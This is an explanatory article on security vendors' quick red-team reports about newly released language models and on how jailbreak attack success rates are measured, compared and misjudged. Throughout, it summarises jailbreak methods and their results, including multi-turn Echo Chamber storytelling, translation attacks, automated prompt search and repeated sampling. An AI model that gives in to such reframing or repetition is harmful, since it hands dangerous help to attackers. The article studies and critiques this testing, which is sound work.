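# Security vendors' red-team reports on newly released AI models

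## What these reports are and who publishes them

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, including requests for help with weapons, malware and fraud. When a prominent new model comes out, companies that sell AI security products often publish reports saying they got it to comply with such requests. Some of these reports appear the day after the release. Cisco published one on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and other firms have since published reports on xAI's Grok-4, OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.

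A vendor here is a firm that sells testing or protection for AI systems and publishes test results. A rapid report is a vendor's test published within hours or days of a model's release or its peak in the news. Rapid reports are easy to confuse with one another because their headlines look much the same, whether they are based on a public list of test questions, a private scoring system, or one conversation that went wrong.

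### The vocabulary, by way of a furniture shop

A jailbreak is an input, or a whole conversation, that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures. In describing an attacking model it built for its own use, OpenAI summarizes the process as sending a prompt, observing the response, and trying again.

Suppose a furniture shop uses a language model to answer customers on its website. Before any conversation starts, the shop gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, and one of them is never to recommend a competitor. A tester wants to know whether the model will obey that instruction. The base prompt is the plain request, which here asks for the name of a rival with better sofas. The model will probably decline it, so the tester tries attacks, which reword the request, disguise it, or build up to it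 over several turns of conversation. The vendor NeuralTrust calls its own multi-turn method Echo Chamber.

A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, then decides whether the attack worked. For example, the judge decides whether a reply that many people like the shop across the road counts as a recommendation. If the judge finds for the attacker on 10 of 50 forbidden goals, the attack success rate (ASR) is 20%. The shop could also install a guardrail, a filter outside the model that stops any reply naming a rival. Promotion of competitors is one of the failures that the vendor SPLX looked for when it tested OpenAI's model in *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025).

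Guardrails make "jailbreak" harder to define, because a prompt can overcome a model's own safeguards without getting past the filter around it. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* covers such a dispute from June 2026. A researcher claimed to have broken the model's safety controls with a prompt. Anthropic replied that this was not a bypass because the technique had not got past its safety classifiers, which are guardrails in the sense above.

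People also use the word "jailbreak" for failures of very different sizes. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguishes a single toxic output from "a recipe you can use to consistently get out harmful, accurate information." In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A vendor that announces a jailbreak may mean either kind of failure, and the only way to tell is to check how many requests it tried.

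### What the vendors sell

SPLX lists three products at the bottom of its GPT-5 report: automated red teaming, which runs simulated attacks against a customer's system; prompt hardening, which rewrites the system prompt to help the model resist attacks; and runtime guardrails, which block unsafe output while the system is in use. One of the three GPT-5 configurations SPLX tested used its own hardened prompt, so the experiment included one of these products. The page ends with an offer of a free scan.

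The other firms offer overlapping products and services. AIM Intelligence, a company in Seoul, sells automated red teaming and real-time guardrails. Its press release, *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026), lists OpenAI, BMW and LG Electronics among its partners and clients. Cisco's AI Defense product uses a method similar to the one Cisco used to test DeepSeek-R1. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, pays outside researchers for the flaws they report. It also offers an attack scanner and a feed of new threats.

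These products largely explain the speed. An automated test kit needs an attacker model that writes the attacks, a target model that receives them, a scoring step that rates the replies, and a log. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes this design in HackAgent, an open-source kit from AI4I, a public research institute in Italy. The kit works through the interface that the developer provides for outside programs to send text and get text back, so it requires no information about the model's internals. To test a new model, the vendor only has to change the target's name and pay for the usage. That cost can be very small. Cisco put the whole cost of its DeepSeek-R1 assessment at under $50.

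Hall (2026) writes in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 0DIN runs its entire catalogue of known jailbreaks on every new model "the moment it ships". Between launches, 0DIN keeps scanning models already in use, and it publishes the standings in its *LLM Security Rankings*.

A kit that is ready on release day uses attacks from before the model existed, though, so it measures only how well the model resists known methods. Developers know many of these methods too. OpenAI trains its production models against its own automated attacker, and a developer that trains against published attacks should do well when tested on them. Hall reports that the number of 0DIN's jailbreaks that worked fell from 130 on Claude Opus 4.7 to 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. That is probably real progress, but the count alone doesn't show whether the models became harder to break in general or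 their developers only blocked the known attacks.

People with no product to sell can use the same methods. The AI4I team tested 7,826 harmful goals on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in hundreds of thousands of attempts, and had a panel of three judge models recheck every apparent success. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models under identical conditions. Vendors also do slower work that isn't tied to a single launch, such as *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which compared a group of closed models for Cisco in May 2026.

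### From launch to headline in four days

NeuralTrust's report on GPT-5 followed earlier work by the firm, which described its Echo Chamber method on 23 June 2025. xAI released Grok-4 on 9 July, and two days later NeuralTrust had jailbroken it by combining that method with another, according to SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release*. Ahmed's *Researchers Jailbreak Elon Musk’s Grok-4 AI Within 48 Hours of Launch* dates the firm's Grok-4 report to 11 July.

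OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August. The next day, Jordà (2025) posted *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling* on NeuralTrust's blog and presented the jailbreak as an adaptation of the Grok-4 case, so the method and the format of the post already existed. Jordà specified that he had tested gpt-5-chat. The headlines shortened this to GPT-5, although OpenAI had launched GPT-5 as a system of several models with a router between them.

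Trade publications then covered the findings. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* combined two vendors' blog posts. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* added a third claim, from the security company Tenable. SC Media also obtained a statement from OpenAI, which discussed improving its safeguards in general but neither confirmed nor disputed the findings. Neither article describes any attempt to repeat the tests. On 11 August the technology site Dark Reading covered NeuralTrust's result, and by that evening SiliconANGLE's *Researchers jailbreak GPT-5 with multi-turn Echo Chamber storytelling* (2025) had also reported it, crediting Dark Reading.

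The result also appears in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The entry, *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025), is dated the same day, 11 August, four days after GPT-5's launch. Its summary is labelled "AI generated". A page at the United Nations University (UNU) repeats SPLX's figures.

### Benchmark, private suite, single demonstration

Cisco tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 harmful behaviours drawn at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 such behaviours in seven categories. Anyone can look up the items and run them on another model. But HarmBench provided only the goals of the attacks. Cisco used its own automated algorithm to carry them out and chose how to judge the replies, detecting refusals automatically with human checks. Because firms can make these choices differently, two HarmBench results can come from quite different tests.

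SPLX's report on GPT-5 uses the vendor's own suite of more than 1,000 attack scenarios to score the model on security, safety, business alignment and trustworthiness. The 0DIN catalogue and the monthly leaderboard from F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of the networking and security company F5, are also vendors' own suites. Such a suite can be large and can treat every model alike, which makes it useful for comparing models within one vendor's results, but results can't be converted from one vendor's scale to another's. Higher scores are better in the SPLX and F5 Labs results, while 0DIN counts successful jailbreaks, so lower is better. Hall's post does not give the size of the 0DIN catalogue, so readers can't calculate a success rate from that count.

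NeuralTrust, Tenable and AIM Intelligence published single demonstrations, in which the tester picks one or a few harmful goals and shows that the model complied. A demonstration proves that the safeguards can fail, which may be all a developer needs to start on a repair. It does not show a buyer how often they fail or whether a rival model would have done better. Outsiders may also be unable to check the result. Gizbot pointed out that AIM Intelligence had released neither its prompts nor its full results for Gemini 3 Pro. There are decent reasons to withhold a working attack on a model in public use, but readers then have to trust the firm's account.

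Ten reports, in order of publication, with FAR.AI included as a nonprofit for comparison:

| Model | Publisher | Model released | Report published | Kind of evidence | Headline claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Cisco | 20 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | Public benchmark | 100% ASR on 50 HarmBench prompts |
| Grok-4 | NeuralTrust | 9 July 2025 | 11 July 2025 | Single demonstration | Jailbroken two days after release |
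| GPT-5 | SPLX | 7 August 2025 | 8 August 2025 | Own suite | "Nearly unusable for enterprise out of the box" |
| GPT-5 (gpt-5-chat) | NeuralTrust | 7 August 2025 | 8 August 2025 | Single demonstration | Safeguards bypassed over several turns |
| GPT-5 | Tenable | 7 August 2025 | 11 August 2025 | Single demonstration | Jailbroken within 24 hours |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIM Intelligence | 18 November 2025 | By 2 December 2025, in the press | Single demonstration | Bypassed in five minutes |
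| Claude Opus 4.6 | AIM Intelligence | 5 February 2026 | 11 February 2026 | Single demonstration | Bypassed in 30 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0DIN | 9 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | Own suite | 11 known jailbreaks worked on day one |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.3 and others | F5 Labs | Various | 14 July 2026 | Own suite, monthly | Scores from 93.08 (Sonnet 5) down to 16.25 (Grok 4.3) |
| Claude Fable 5 and three others | FAR.AI | 9 June 2026 (Fable 5) | 29 July 2026 | Own suite, built from public techniques | No universal jailbreak on two models, hundreds on the other two |

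The short times in the headlines are mostly the vendors' own measure of how fast the attack went, and the gap between release and publication is often longer. Tenable claims a jailbreak within 24 hours of GPT-5's launch in a post that it published four days after the launch. AIM Intelligence says that it bypassed Claude Opus 4.6 "in just 30 minutes following its release", which could mean half an hour of work or half an hour after launch. The announcement came most of a week later either way. (The firm gives 6 February as the release date. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a table of models, has 5 February, and the time difference with Seoul probably accounts for the gap.)

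Android Magazine (2025), on 2 December, and Android Authority both credit the claim of a five-minute jailbreak of Gemini 3 Pro to South Korea's Maeil Business Newspaper. In its February press release, AIM Intelligence dated the jailbreak to "recent weeks", though at least ten weeks had passed.

Cisco published its report eleven days after DeepSeek-R1's release, too late to claim that it had broken the model within a day. The timing followed the news coverage more than the release. Cisco explains that the model had been in the headlines for a week, with little discussion of its security.

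0DIN had the least time for testing. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the US government restricted it on 12 June, and access returned on 1 July, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. 0DIN therefore had about three days to run its tests, and it published its report on 16 June, while the model was still offline.

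## How an attack success rate is calculated and when two can be compared

Cisco's report on DeepSeek-R1 gives an attack success rate of 100%. Whether that figure can be meaningfully compared with another firm's figure for another model depends on which requests the testers used, how many attempts they made, and who or what judged the responses. Press coverage usually omits these details.

### From a list of requests to a percentage

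In the furniture shop example, the tester chooses 50 base prompts, each with its own goal. She applies an attack to each prompt and has a judge mark the model's replies. If she tries each goal more than once, she combines the marks into one verdict per goal, usually by counting the goal as met if any attempt succeeded. The attack success rate is the number of goals met divided by 50.

With n goals and up to K attempts at each, the calculation is:

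ASR = (number of goals with at least one success in K attempts) / n

This is the one-shot rate when K is 1 and the best-of-K rate when K is larger. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) call these ASR@1 and ASR@N, which are clearer than most of the labels in use. Some papers use "Top-1" for a best-of-K rate, while others use it for the score of the single best attack across all goals.

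An attack success rate (ASR) is normally the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked, so the name is a little misleading. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 50 goals, and the model complies once on each of 10 goals. The success rate is 20% by goals (10 of 50) and 2% by attempts (10 of 500). People call both figures an ASR. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026), from the IT company Infosys, defines ASR as the share of inputs that produced a jailbroken reply, which would be 2% in this example.

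### What two rates must have in common

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), by a group at Microsoft, is the fullest treatment of the problem. It begins with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of those on the standard treatment. The survival rate is higher on the new treatment, but a doctor who calls that treatment better is also making a claim about future patients and about what "better" means, since side effects and cost may matter too. And if the trial had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, nobody would accept the claim, however many patients had enrolled. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that people who compare ASRs often make this kind of mistake.

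On their account, an ASR estimates the probability that a certain kind of attack achieves a certain kind of goal. Two ASRs support a conclusion about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, if they meet two conditions. It must make sense to compare the two probabilities, which the group calls conceptual coherence. Each ASR must also measure its own probability accurately, which they call measurement validity. A bigger sample reduces only random error, so it helps with neither condition.

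To say exactly what the quantity is, a tester needs a threat model. Theirs has three parts:

- the success criteria, which settle what kind of reply to a given request counts as undesirable behaviour
- the distribution of goals, meaning the whole population of harmful requests that the test is supposed to represent
- the conditions of attack, such as what the attacker knows, what he can change and what resources he has

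For the furniture shop, a success might be any reply that names and praises a rival. The goals would be the various ways customers might ask. The conditions might be that the attacker types into the chat window, can't see the system prompt and gives up after ten messages. The actual test uses a judge to approximate the success criteria and a short list of base prompts to approximate the distribution of goals. Both approximations may be poor, and they cause much of the trouble with ASRs.

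An exact definition can also be useless. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts a reply as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A simple program could apply that rule without error, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

The group reviewed the research literature and found that papers often define their ASR ambiguously and that the published code often omits the calculation. Outsiders usually can't fix this afterwards unless the testers kept detailed logs. The group had to run new experiments for their own paper because reanalysing other people's records wasn't enough. A vendor's blog post that gives a single percentage is unlikely to be clearer than academic papers with published code.

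### What happens when the tester keeps asking

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may get nine refusals and then an answer. Suppose a prompt has a probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

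1 − (1 − p)^K

If a prompt works 1% of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1% in one attempt, about 60% in 90 attempts and 98% in 392, even though the prompt and the model stay the same.

The number 392 comes from a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for a well-known rival on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Their method collected eight replies under each of 49 model settings, or 392 per goal, and a scoring model then picked the most promising one for the judge. The rival method got one reply per goal. The paper therefore compared something close to a best-of-392 rate with a one-shot rate, which is the survival mistake from the medical example.

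Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 replies at every setting. The one-shot rate stayed around 0.2 at nearly every setting, but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. They conclude that the settings had little effect by themselves, and that the high scores came from combining a lot of randomness with many attempts and a rule that counts a single success as enough.

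Repeated attempts can raise one model's success rate and leave another's unchanged, even when both have the same one-shot rate. Suppose a model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80. Its one-shot rate is 20%, and it is still 20% after 49 attempts at each request. If a model instead complies with each of the 100 requests a fifth of the time, its one-shot rate is also 20%, but after 49 attempts practically every request has succeeded at least once. Because success rates differ between prompts, the formula above applies only to one prompt at a time, and putting an average one-shot rate into it does not give the best-of-K rate.

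Feng and colleagues offer a way round this. They model the spread of success probabilities across prompts with a standard bell-or-slope-shaped family of curves called the Beta distribution, and they derive a rule for how the share of unmet goals shrinks. If a tester knows that share after n attempts, then after a larger number N it is roughly:

unmet after N = (unmet after n) × (n / N)^a

The exponent a depends on the test. It is small when many prompts almost never succeed, in which case extra attempts add little. With a = 0.4, for example, if attacks still failed on 40% of goals after 100 attempts, they would fail on about 16% after 1,000, so the ASR would rise from 60% to 84%. Using 100 attempts per prompt, Feng and colleagues predicted the results of 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the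 ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another after one attempt but a higher rate after 15.

Repetition can raise the success rate so much that an attack should beat plain repetition before anyone calls it effective. Chouldechova and colleagues made this comparison on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 160 base prompts from an evaluation by Chu and colleagues of 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. That evaluation gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts per goal, but it used only one attempt per prompt to calculate the baseline rate, which is the share of base prompts that succeed with no attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain prompt 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, the success rate was 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original evaluation had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others had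 scored below 0.6.

The group does not compare 0.83 with 0.88 because they used a different judge, though they expect the two judges would mostly agree. They conclude only that sophisticated methods may do no better than repeating the request, and that the inventor of a new method should have to show otherwise. A temperature of 2.0 is also very high, and some of the 160 requests were harmless. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the figure helps show how the measure behaves but is not evidence about any model on sale now.

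*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment on the same Llama 2 model at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open models. The researchers sent 50 harmful requests without using any attack. None succeeded with one attempt each. With 100 attempts each, a judge model counted 50% of the goals as met, and the researchers' own informal reading of the replies gave about 42%. The exact figures are uncertain because the experiment was run only once and nobody has checked the judge independently, but a rise from zero to near half is hard to explain as noise.

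Testers also choose among versions of an attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one well-known method in nine configurations on 100 requests to a small open model, Mistral-7B. The best configuration succeeded on 69% of the requests, and the average was 39.7%. Different configurations worked on different requests, so at least one succeeded on 88% of them. With a second method and 36 configurations, the best result was 81%, the average was about 16%, and at least one configuration succeeded on every request. These figures are all valid, but they measure slightly different things. A vendor that runs a whole catalogue of attacks and counts a goal as met if any of them works is reporting the equivalent of the 88%, and shouldn't compare it with a rival's average.

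Best-of-K rates are useful to a company that wants to know whether a determined attacker will eventually get through, since a real attacker can keep trying. The one-shot rate is a better guide to what happens when somebody tries a known trick once. A best-of-K rate shouldn't be compared with a one-shot rate, and an attack given 50 attempts shouldn't be compared with a baseline given one.

### When the judge is wrong

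Suppose now that two testers use the same goals and the same number of attempts. Their rates may still differ because of the judge. Let α be the true success rate, the share of replies that really meet the success criteria. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of real failures that the judge wrongly marks as successes. In a one-shot test, the ASR that the tester should expect is:

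ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

The expected ASR is the sum of the successes the judge correctly labels and the failures it wrongly labels as successes. If a model never gives a harmful answer, α is zero and its expected ASR equals the judge's false positive rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, A and B. Both have a true success rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, yet the ASR is 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of A's real successes and wrongly flags 16% of its failures. Out of 100 replies from A, 50 of them real successes, it therefore counts 38 real successes and 8 false ones, for a total of 46. For B, it catches 90% of the real successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, so it counts 45 and 15, for a total of 60. A buyer would think A was clearly safer, but the whole difference comes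 from the judge's errors.

It follows that a single accuracy figure for a judge, even a good one, isn't enough. The tester needs both error rates, and she needs them separately for each system. If she has them, she can rearrange the formula and recover the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.5 for both A and B. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, jailbreak studies rarely assess their judges separately for each system, and report the results even less often.

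The choice of judge can also reverse which of two models looks safer. In a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, a rule-based judge gave one attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a ChatGPT model did the judging, the figures were 64% and 36%.

Repetition makes false positives much worse, because each attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues work out a hypothetical case using the same formula as before, with the false positive rate in place of p. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and each goal gets 50 attempts, the judge will count about 39.5% of the goals as met even if the model never gives a harmful answer. This assumes the mistakes are independent, which they may not be. But a judge that seems very accurate on single replies can still be unfit for a best-of-50 test.

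### Harmless requests and useless answers

The base prompts can also be flawed. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 base prompts meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, with ten in each of 16 categories. Without any attack, models complied with 31% to 52% of them overall and with more than 80% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were not harmful, which makes these rates less alarming. One prompt, for instance, asked about the paid subscription model of adult websites.

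They checked the ten prompts in the political activities category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one prompt would clearly have violated the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Several prompts only asked whether the model could do something, so a model could answer "yes, tell me more" without having done it. Chu and colleagues had cited this category as one where attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit ban.

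Comparisons between categories are also weak because nobody has made sure the requests are equally hard to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. If a model has a higher ASR on fraud than on hate speech, the difference may only reflect how the two lists of requests were written. The same caution applies to category scores in vendors' own suites, including SPLX's.

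Even a truly harmful request may get a useless answer. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate for an attack on GPT-4 that translated requests into Scots Gaelic, but the replies they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They attributed the gap to judges that count any reply without an explicit refusal as a success, and they built a measure, StrongREJECT, that also accounts for the reply's content.

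StrongREJECT has 313 forbidden requests and its own scoring method. A judge model decides whether the reply refuses, and then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After converting both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, it calculates:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing reply that is neither specific nor convincing. If a willing reply is rated 4 and 2, the ratings convert to 0.75 and 0.25, and the reply scores 0.5. The average of these scores is not an ASR, because an average of 0.5 could mean that half the replies were fully useful or that all of them were half useful. To get an ASR, the tester has to choose a cut-off and count the goals that score above it.

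The researchers compared nine automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, a simple search for refusal phrases rated the replies 0.48 too high on average. StrongREJECT with its written instructions was only 0.01 too high, and the classifier that comes with HarmBench had a similarly small average error. The researchers also found that many jailbreaks disappoint partly because the attacks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to make the model worse at answering. The same attacks lowered the quality of replies even from a model that hardly ever refused because its makers had removed its safety training. The models of the time were still far from safe, since an attacker who could pick the best of 37 methods for each request would have scored at least 0.95 on all three models in that test.

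Later work supports StrongREJECT's main criticism but also casts doubt on judges in general, including StrongREJECT's own. Nguyen and colleagues retested the translation attack on three small open models. Its success rate was 96.0% when measured by searching the replies for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when measured by a judge model following StrongREJECT's instructions. The researchers also read 50 replies selected from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

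*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) presents human ratings of 6,642 replies from four open models and finds that four widely used judge models agreed with the human raters only slightly more often than chance. The researchers asked for human ratings only where StrongREJECT's judge had already flagged a reply as harmful, so the sample left out the plain refusals that are easy to classify. Vendors' tests include plenty of those refusals, so judges probably agree with humans more often there. But every success counted in an ASR is a flagged reply, so the study still casts doubt on those successes. In one comparison, the attack with the highest ASR fell to last place once the researchers allowed for flagged replies that weren't harmful. That attack can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives a judge many chances to flag a harmless reply.

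Adding more judges may not help much. On some kinds of request, the judges in that study agreed almost unanimously with each other but disagreed with the humans. AI4I's panel of three judge models is probably better than a single judge, but the three could agree and still be wrong. A report should also give the judge's instructions along with the model's name, because *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) finds that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on both the model and the wording of its instructions.

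### When one success is enough

Chouldechova and colleagues make an exception for what they call existence proofs, red teaming that only tries to show that a failure is possible or to find kinds of failure nobody had thought of. These tests don't try to measure anything, so they don't need a list of goals or a success rate.

This exception covers the single demonstrations by NeuralTrust, Tenable and AIM Intelligence as long as the firms claim only that a model's safeguards failed. It does not cover claims that one model is less safe than another or that a model fails often, because those are claims about rates.

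The group makes four recommendations for people who want to compare rates. Testers should define clearly what they are measuring, for instance with a threat model. They should make sure that the quantities behind the two rates are comparable and bear on the conclusion they want to draw. They should check that complying with the base prompts would count as a success under their own criteria. And they should measure the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack, and correct for any large differences. The first three mostly take thought and a few extra paragraphs, but the fourth requires human ratings of a fresh sample of replies for every model, which is difficult for a firm that publishes the day after a launch.

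### What to look for beside the percentage

To interpret a published ASR, a reader needs to know:

- How many goals there were, how the testers chose them and whether outsiders can read them. With 313 goals, chance alone can move the result by up to about 5 percentage points either way, at 90% confidence. With 50 goals, the number Cisco used, the same calculation gives up to about 12.
- Which version of the model the testers used, with what system prompt, guardrails and temperature.
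- How many attempts each goal got, and whether the percentage counts goals or single attempts.
- How many attacks or configurations the testers tried, and whether they report the best one, the average or all of them together.
- The baseline rate on the same goals, with as many attempts as the attack had.
- What counted as a success, who or what decided, and how often that judge is wrong about replies from this particular model.
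- Whether the same judge also guided the attack. An automated search that keeps whatever the judge likes may end up with replies that fool the judge and help nobody.
- Whether the testers ran the whole test more than once. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an ASR belongs to one session and may not come out the same again.

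## Tests on a public benchmark: DeepSeek-R1 and the 100% figure

Cisco's 100% attack success rate for DeepSeek-R1 comes from 50 publicly available requests. Four days after Cisco's blog post, the same researchers released a paper with many of the details the post had left out, so outsiders can reconstruct this test better than those in most rapid reports. R1 still looks very weak after that reconstruction. But the stark contrast Cisco drew with other leading models is clear for only three of the five it compared, and little evidence supports the explanation Cisco suggested.

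### What HarmBench contains

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) created *HarmBench* to make attack methods comparable. Earlier papers had used at least nine different set-ups with little overlap, so nobody could tell which method was strongest. The researchers summarised the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote by hand a large set of harmful behaviours that most reasonable people would not want a public model to exhibit.

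HarmBench contains 510 behaviours, of which 110 involve an image. The other 400, which are the ones Cisco mentions, are text only. The seven categories are cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities and general harm.

Half of the text behaviours are "standard", meaning plain requests with no background. Another hundred ask for copyrighted text. The last hundred are "contextual" requests, which come with specific material, such as a profile of the voter for whom the model is asked to write false claims about an election. Mazeika and colleagues wanted many of the behaviours to be things a search engine couldn't already provide, and relied on the contextual and image behaviours for that. Srivastava and colleagues add that realistic context of this kind substantially raises attackers' success rates.

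HarmBench includes a standard testing procedure as well as a set of requests. Mazeika and colleagues found that the reply length a tester allows could change the success rate by up to 30% under older scoring methods, so they fixed the length. They also supplied a classifier, a model trained to judge whether a reply exhibits the requested behaviour. A test that uses only HarmBench's requests is not standardised in these ways.

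Cisco also calculated its attack success rate (ASR) differently. Mazeika and colleagues define the ASR as the share of test prompts that elicit the behaviour they target, while Cisco reported the share of behaviours for which it found at least one jailbreak.

### How Cisco got 50 out of 50

Robust Intelligence, a security company that Cisco had acquired, conducted the test with the University of Pennsylvania. According to Cisco's post, the team ran its attack algorithm on the 50 prompts with the target models set to temperature 0. Cisco does not say whether the cost of under $50 covers R1 alone or all six models.

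*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) is by the six researchers whom Cisco names in its post. It gives the same scores as the post for R1 and four of the five comparison models, so it almost certainly describes the same experiment. It adds that the 50 sampled behaviours came only from the benchmark's standard set, a pool of 200 plain requests. This explains why Cisco's post mentions six categories of harm in the sample and seven in the benchmark.

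According to the paper, an attacker model wrote 16 prompts per behaviour in each of 15 rounds, improving them against open models, and the researchers then sent the whole collection to the target. Each behaviour was therefore tested with up to 240 different prompts, and the 100% means that for every behaviour, at least one prompt worked.

Success against the other models depended heavily on the number of attempts. When the researchers sent GPT-4o only the most promising prompt for each behaviour, they succeeded on 28–42% of behaviours, depending on which open model had guided the search, compared with 78–94% when they sent all the prompts. The success rate rose from 34–56% to 84–96% on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and from 2–4% to 10–18% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where it reached 36% when three open models guided the search together.

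Sabbaghi and colleagues give no single-prompt rate for R1. The omission matters because 240 attempts push several models close to the top of the scale, where fairly weak and extremely weak models score about the same. A single-prompt rate of 90% would have shown that R1 was much weaker than the other models, while a rate of 45% would have put it alongside Llama and GPT-4o.

#### What counted as a success

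Cisco writes that every prompt got an "affirmative answer" from R1. An affirmative answer is not necessarily harmful, and the post's mention of refusal detection adds to the concern that some of the answers counted were harmless.

The researchers judged replies with HarmBench's classifier, using slightly altered instructions that require a reply to be detailed, harmful and a clear instance of the behaviour requested. They then checked every proposed jailbreak by hand. Code with errors still counts as a success, so a success shows that the model attempted the harmful task but doesn't prove that its output would work.

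The manual check mattered a great deal because the attacker made 240 independent attempts per goal. With that many attempts, a false positive rate of just 1% would credit the attacker with about 91% of goals on a perfectly safe model. Sabbaghi and colleagues don't report how many of the judge's successes they rejected, so the effect of the manual check is unknown. The attacker's search was guided by scores from other models rather than from the judge, which makes it less likely that the search simply found prompts that fooled the judge.

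#### Temperature 0

Cisco calls temperature 0 "the most conservative setting" and explains that it makes results reproducible. At this setting, a model picks its most likely next word every time. This makes the model more predictable but not more careful, because a model whose most likely reply is to comply will comply every time. Mazeika and colleagues also use output without randomness, but for efficiency. In *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm*, ITPro wrongly interpreted Cisco's phrase to mean that each model was set to follow its safeguards as strictly as possible.

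Temperature 0 may also understate how often attacks succeed, because without randomness an attacker gains nothing by sending the same prompt twice. The other models might have scored somewhat worse at an ordinary temperature. But Sabbaghi and colleagues explain that they couldn't set OpenAI's o1-preview to temperature 0 at the time.

### What the comparison supports

The press took the scores for individual models from a chart published by Cisco. The table lists these scores beside the paper's figures. The last column gives exact 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the number of successes out of 50.

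| Model | Cisco's post | Paper | Successes out of 50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 50 | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% | 96% | 48 | 86% to 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 86% | 43 | 73% to 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 64% | 32 | 49% to 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 36% | 18 | 23% to 51% |
| o1-preview | 26% | 56% | 13 in the post, 28 in the paper | 15% to 40%, or 41% to 70% |

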